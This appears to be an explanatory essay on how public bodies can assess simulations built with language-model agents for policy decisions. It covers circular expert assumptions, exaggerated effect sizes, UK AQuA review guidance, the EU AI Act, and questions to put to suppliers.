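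A simulation can rank policies correctly even if it gets the size of every effect wrong. Suppose three policies would actually reduce homelessness by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, and a prompt that requires improvement adds 3 points to each. The simulated effects are then 5, 6 and 7, so the order is still right. But if the language model has learned the experts' enthusiasm for the first policy and adds 3 points only to that one, the effects become 5, 3 and 4, and the least effective policy ranks first. Before using a ranking, a public body therefore needs to know whether the simulation treated the experts' favoured option differently from the others.

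Forecasts of how large a policy's effect will be need the strongest evidence, because a policy can work and still be a waste of money. Suppose a city of 100,000 adults offers $50 to everyone who gets vaccinated, and 60,000 would have done so anyway. If the payment persuades another 10,000, the city spends $350 for each additional person. If it persuades only 2,000, the city spends $1,550. A simulation that exaggerates effects, as GPT-4 did when it predicted survey experiments, could lead the city to expect the lower cost when it will actually pay the higher one.

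### Would official guidance reveal a shared source?

British guidance gives a reviewer a good starting point. The current edition of *The AQuA Book*, which the Government Analysis Function published in July 2025, requires an independent reviewer, called the "assurer". It recommends more checking for new methods and for analysis with large effects on the public, and both conditions would often apply to simulations that use LLM agents. It also covers "black box" models, whose inner workings people can't easily see or explain, and counts most AI among them. A department that hires a contractor remains accountable for meeting these requirements.

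The assumptions log is the most useful document for detecting circularity. The Government Analysis Function wants analysts to record each assumption's effect and reliability, who made it, when and why, and who approved it. If the Barcelona team had kept such a log, the entry for the fine might have named a lawyer from Arrels, the homelessness charity that helped choose the rules.

Even so, a reviewer could miss the connection. The log covers inputs to the analysis, but the specialists' label for the fine is not an input to the program, so nobody has to record who chose it. The assurer has to be independent of the analyst but not of the specialists, and may share the specialists' beliefs. For an LLM agent, the log can record the model and the official who approved it, but not the charity reports from which the model learned what happens to people after a fine. Departments could partly fix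 this by logging each value classification with its author, its date and the names of the modellers who knew about it.

The European Union's AI Act is less certain to help. In *The Transparency Imperative*, Belfrage, Lorig and colleagues (2025) examined whether it covers agent-based models. The Act defines an AI system as one that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Most policy models produce such outputs, but an analyst usually supervises the models, and their agents act only in a virtual world. Belfrage and colleagues expect courts to decide whether the Act applies, and they advise modellers to assume that it does.

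If it does, the strictest duties cover only uses that the Act classes as high-risk. Its list includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits but has no entry for simulating a proposed policy. Providers of high-risk systems have to document their main design choices and assumptions, which could reveal a shared source. For most uses on the list, however, they assess their own compliance. The duties also start later than Belfrage and colleagues expected, because an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

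Current practice falls well short of what a reviewer would need. Belfrage and colleagues examined 34 publications about agent-based models built for policy work. About 94% reported some validation, if an expert finding the output plausible counts as validation. Only three also made the model's code or a formal description available and gave its users a written report. When the researchers required both the code and a formal description, and did not accept expert opinion alone as validation, none qualified.

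A public body needs the model as well as the written report. During the COVID-19 pandemic, reports by epidemiologists at Imperial College London influenced governments around the world, but critics complained that they could not inspect the model's inner workings.

### Cheap trials and borrowed authority

The case for simulation is strongest where a real trial would be dangerous. A university can't stage a bomb threat at a graduation, for example, to find out which exit people choose. Simulations are also quick enough to repeat. GovTech says that organising and analysing focus groups can take months, so officers can't test every draft on real people.

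*No Humans Were Harmed in the Making of This Paper* (2025) argues that language models reduce researcher bias because agents' behaviour comes from patterns the models have learned rather than from direct programming. This argument is less convincing when researchers have told the agents to be stubborn, or when the learned patterns include the experts' own opinion.

Avoiding a harmful trial is also different from avoiding interviews, because asking rough sleepers what they did after their last fine harms nobody if the interviewer treats them decently. Pereira and Xing worry that organisations will hold fewer interviews once they can simulate the answers. They imagine telling a community that a model predicted its views and nobody asked for them. Many people would reasonably feel unheard, even if the prediction was correct.

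A public body can sometimes run a small real-world test instead of relying on a simulation alone or running a full-scale experiment. The Cabinet Office's *Test, Learn and Grow Playbook* (2026) recommends testing the riskiest assumptions this way, meaning those that matter most and have the least evidence. In Liverpool, a team working on children's respiratory health had assumed that referring families to one important service, such as housing support, would work better than referring them to several. There was little evidence either way, so the team planned a test that offered several. A simulation can help find such assumptions, which small tests can then check.

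The more serious objection is that a simulation can give a value judgment the authority of a fact. If a lawyer tells a council that a fine discriminates against the poor, councillors can ask what the lawyer means and disagree. If an official says that a simulation of 10,000 residents has shown it, disagreement looks like a refusal to accept the facts. But the simulation may only have shown that the Gini coefficient rises by 2%. Somebody still has to decide whether that amounts to discrimination, and whether the benefits of the fine could justify it. Councillors, unlike the simulation's supplier, answer to voters for that decision.

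This objection applies to using the word "discriminates" in the results, not to simulating the fine. An official can report the measured change, the assumptions that produced it and the specialists' judgement separately, so councillors can accept one and reject another.

### Questions for the supplier

Before a public body relies on a result, it should get written answers to these questions:

1. **Which decision could the result change?** The Cabinet Office advises teams to test only when they know how the results could affect their next steps, and to agree early on what would make them continue, change course or stop. If a council will introduce the fine whatever the simulation shows, it is buying an argument and not evidence.
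2. **Who chose the label, the rules and the measure?** The answer should cover the people who wrote the prompts and every job that a language model did, since one model may have written the policy, played the residents and judged the outcome.
3. **Which results would have made you change the model?** In the vaccine study, a weak policy that outperformed a strong one was a reason to drop a language model. The supplier should list every version and model it rejected, with the reasons.
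4. **How well did the method predict the measured effect of a similar policy?** The supplier should also report how well a simple guess would have done, such as "no effect". Accurate predictions of opinions don't answer this question.
5. **Which affected people have seen the assumptions?** A rough sleeper may know at once that nobody pays the fine, which neither the lawyers nor the language model had considered.
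6. **Can an outside reviewer run the simulation again with other assumptions?** The reviewer needs the code, the prompts, the exact version of the language model and permission to publish what they find. It is easiest to insist on this before signing the contract.

If a supplier refuses to disclose its prompts for commercial reasons, the public body can still test the simulated objections with a focus group of real people, but it should not cite the simulation as a reason for its decision.
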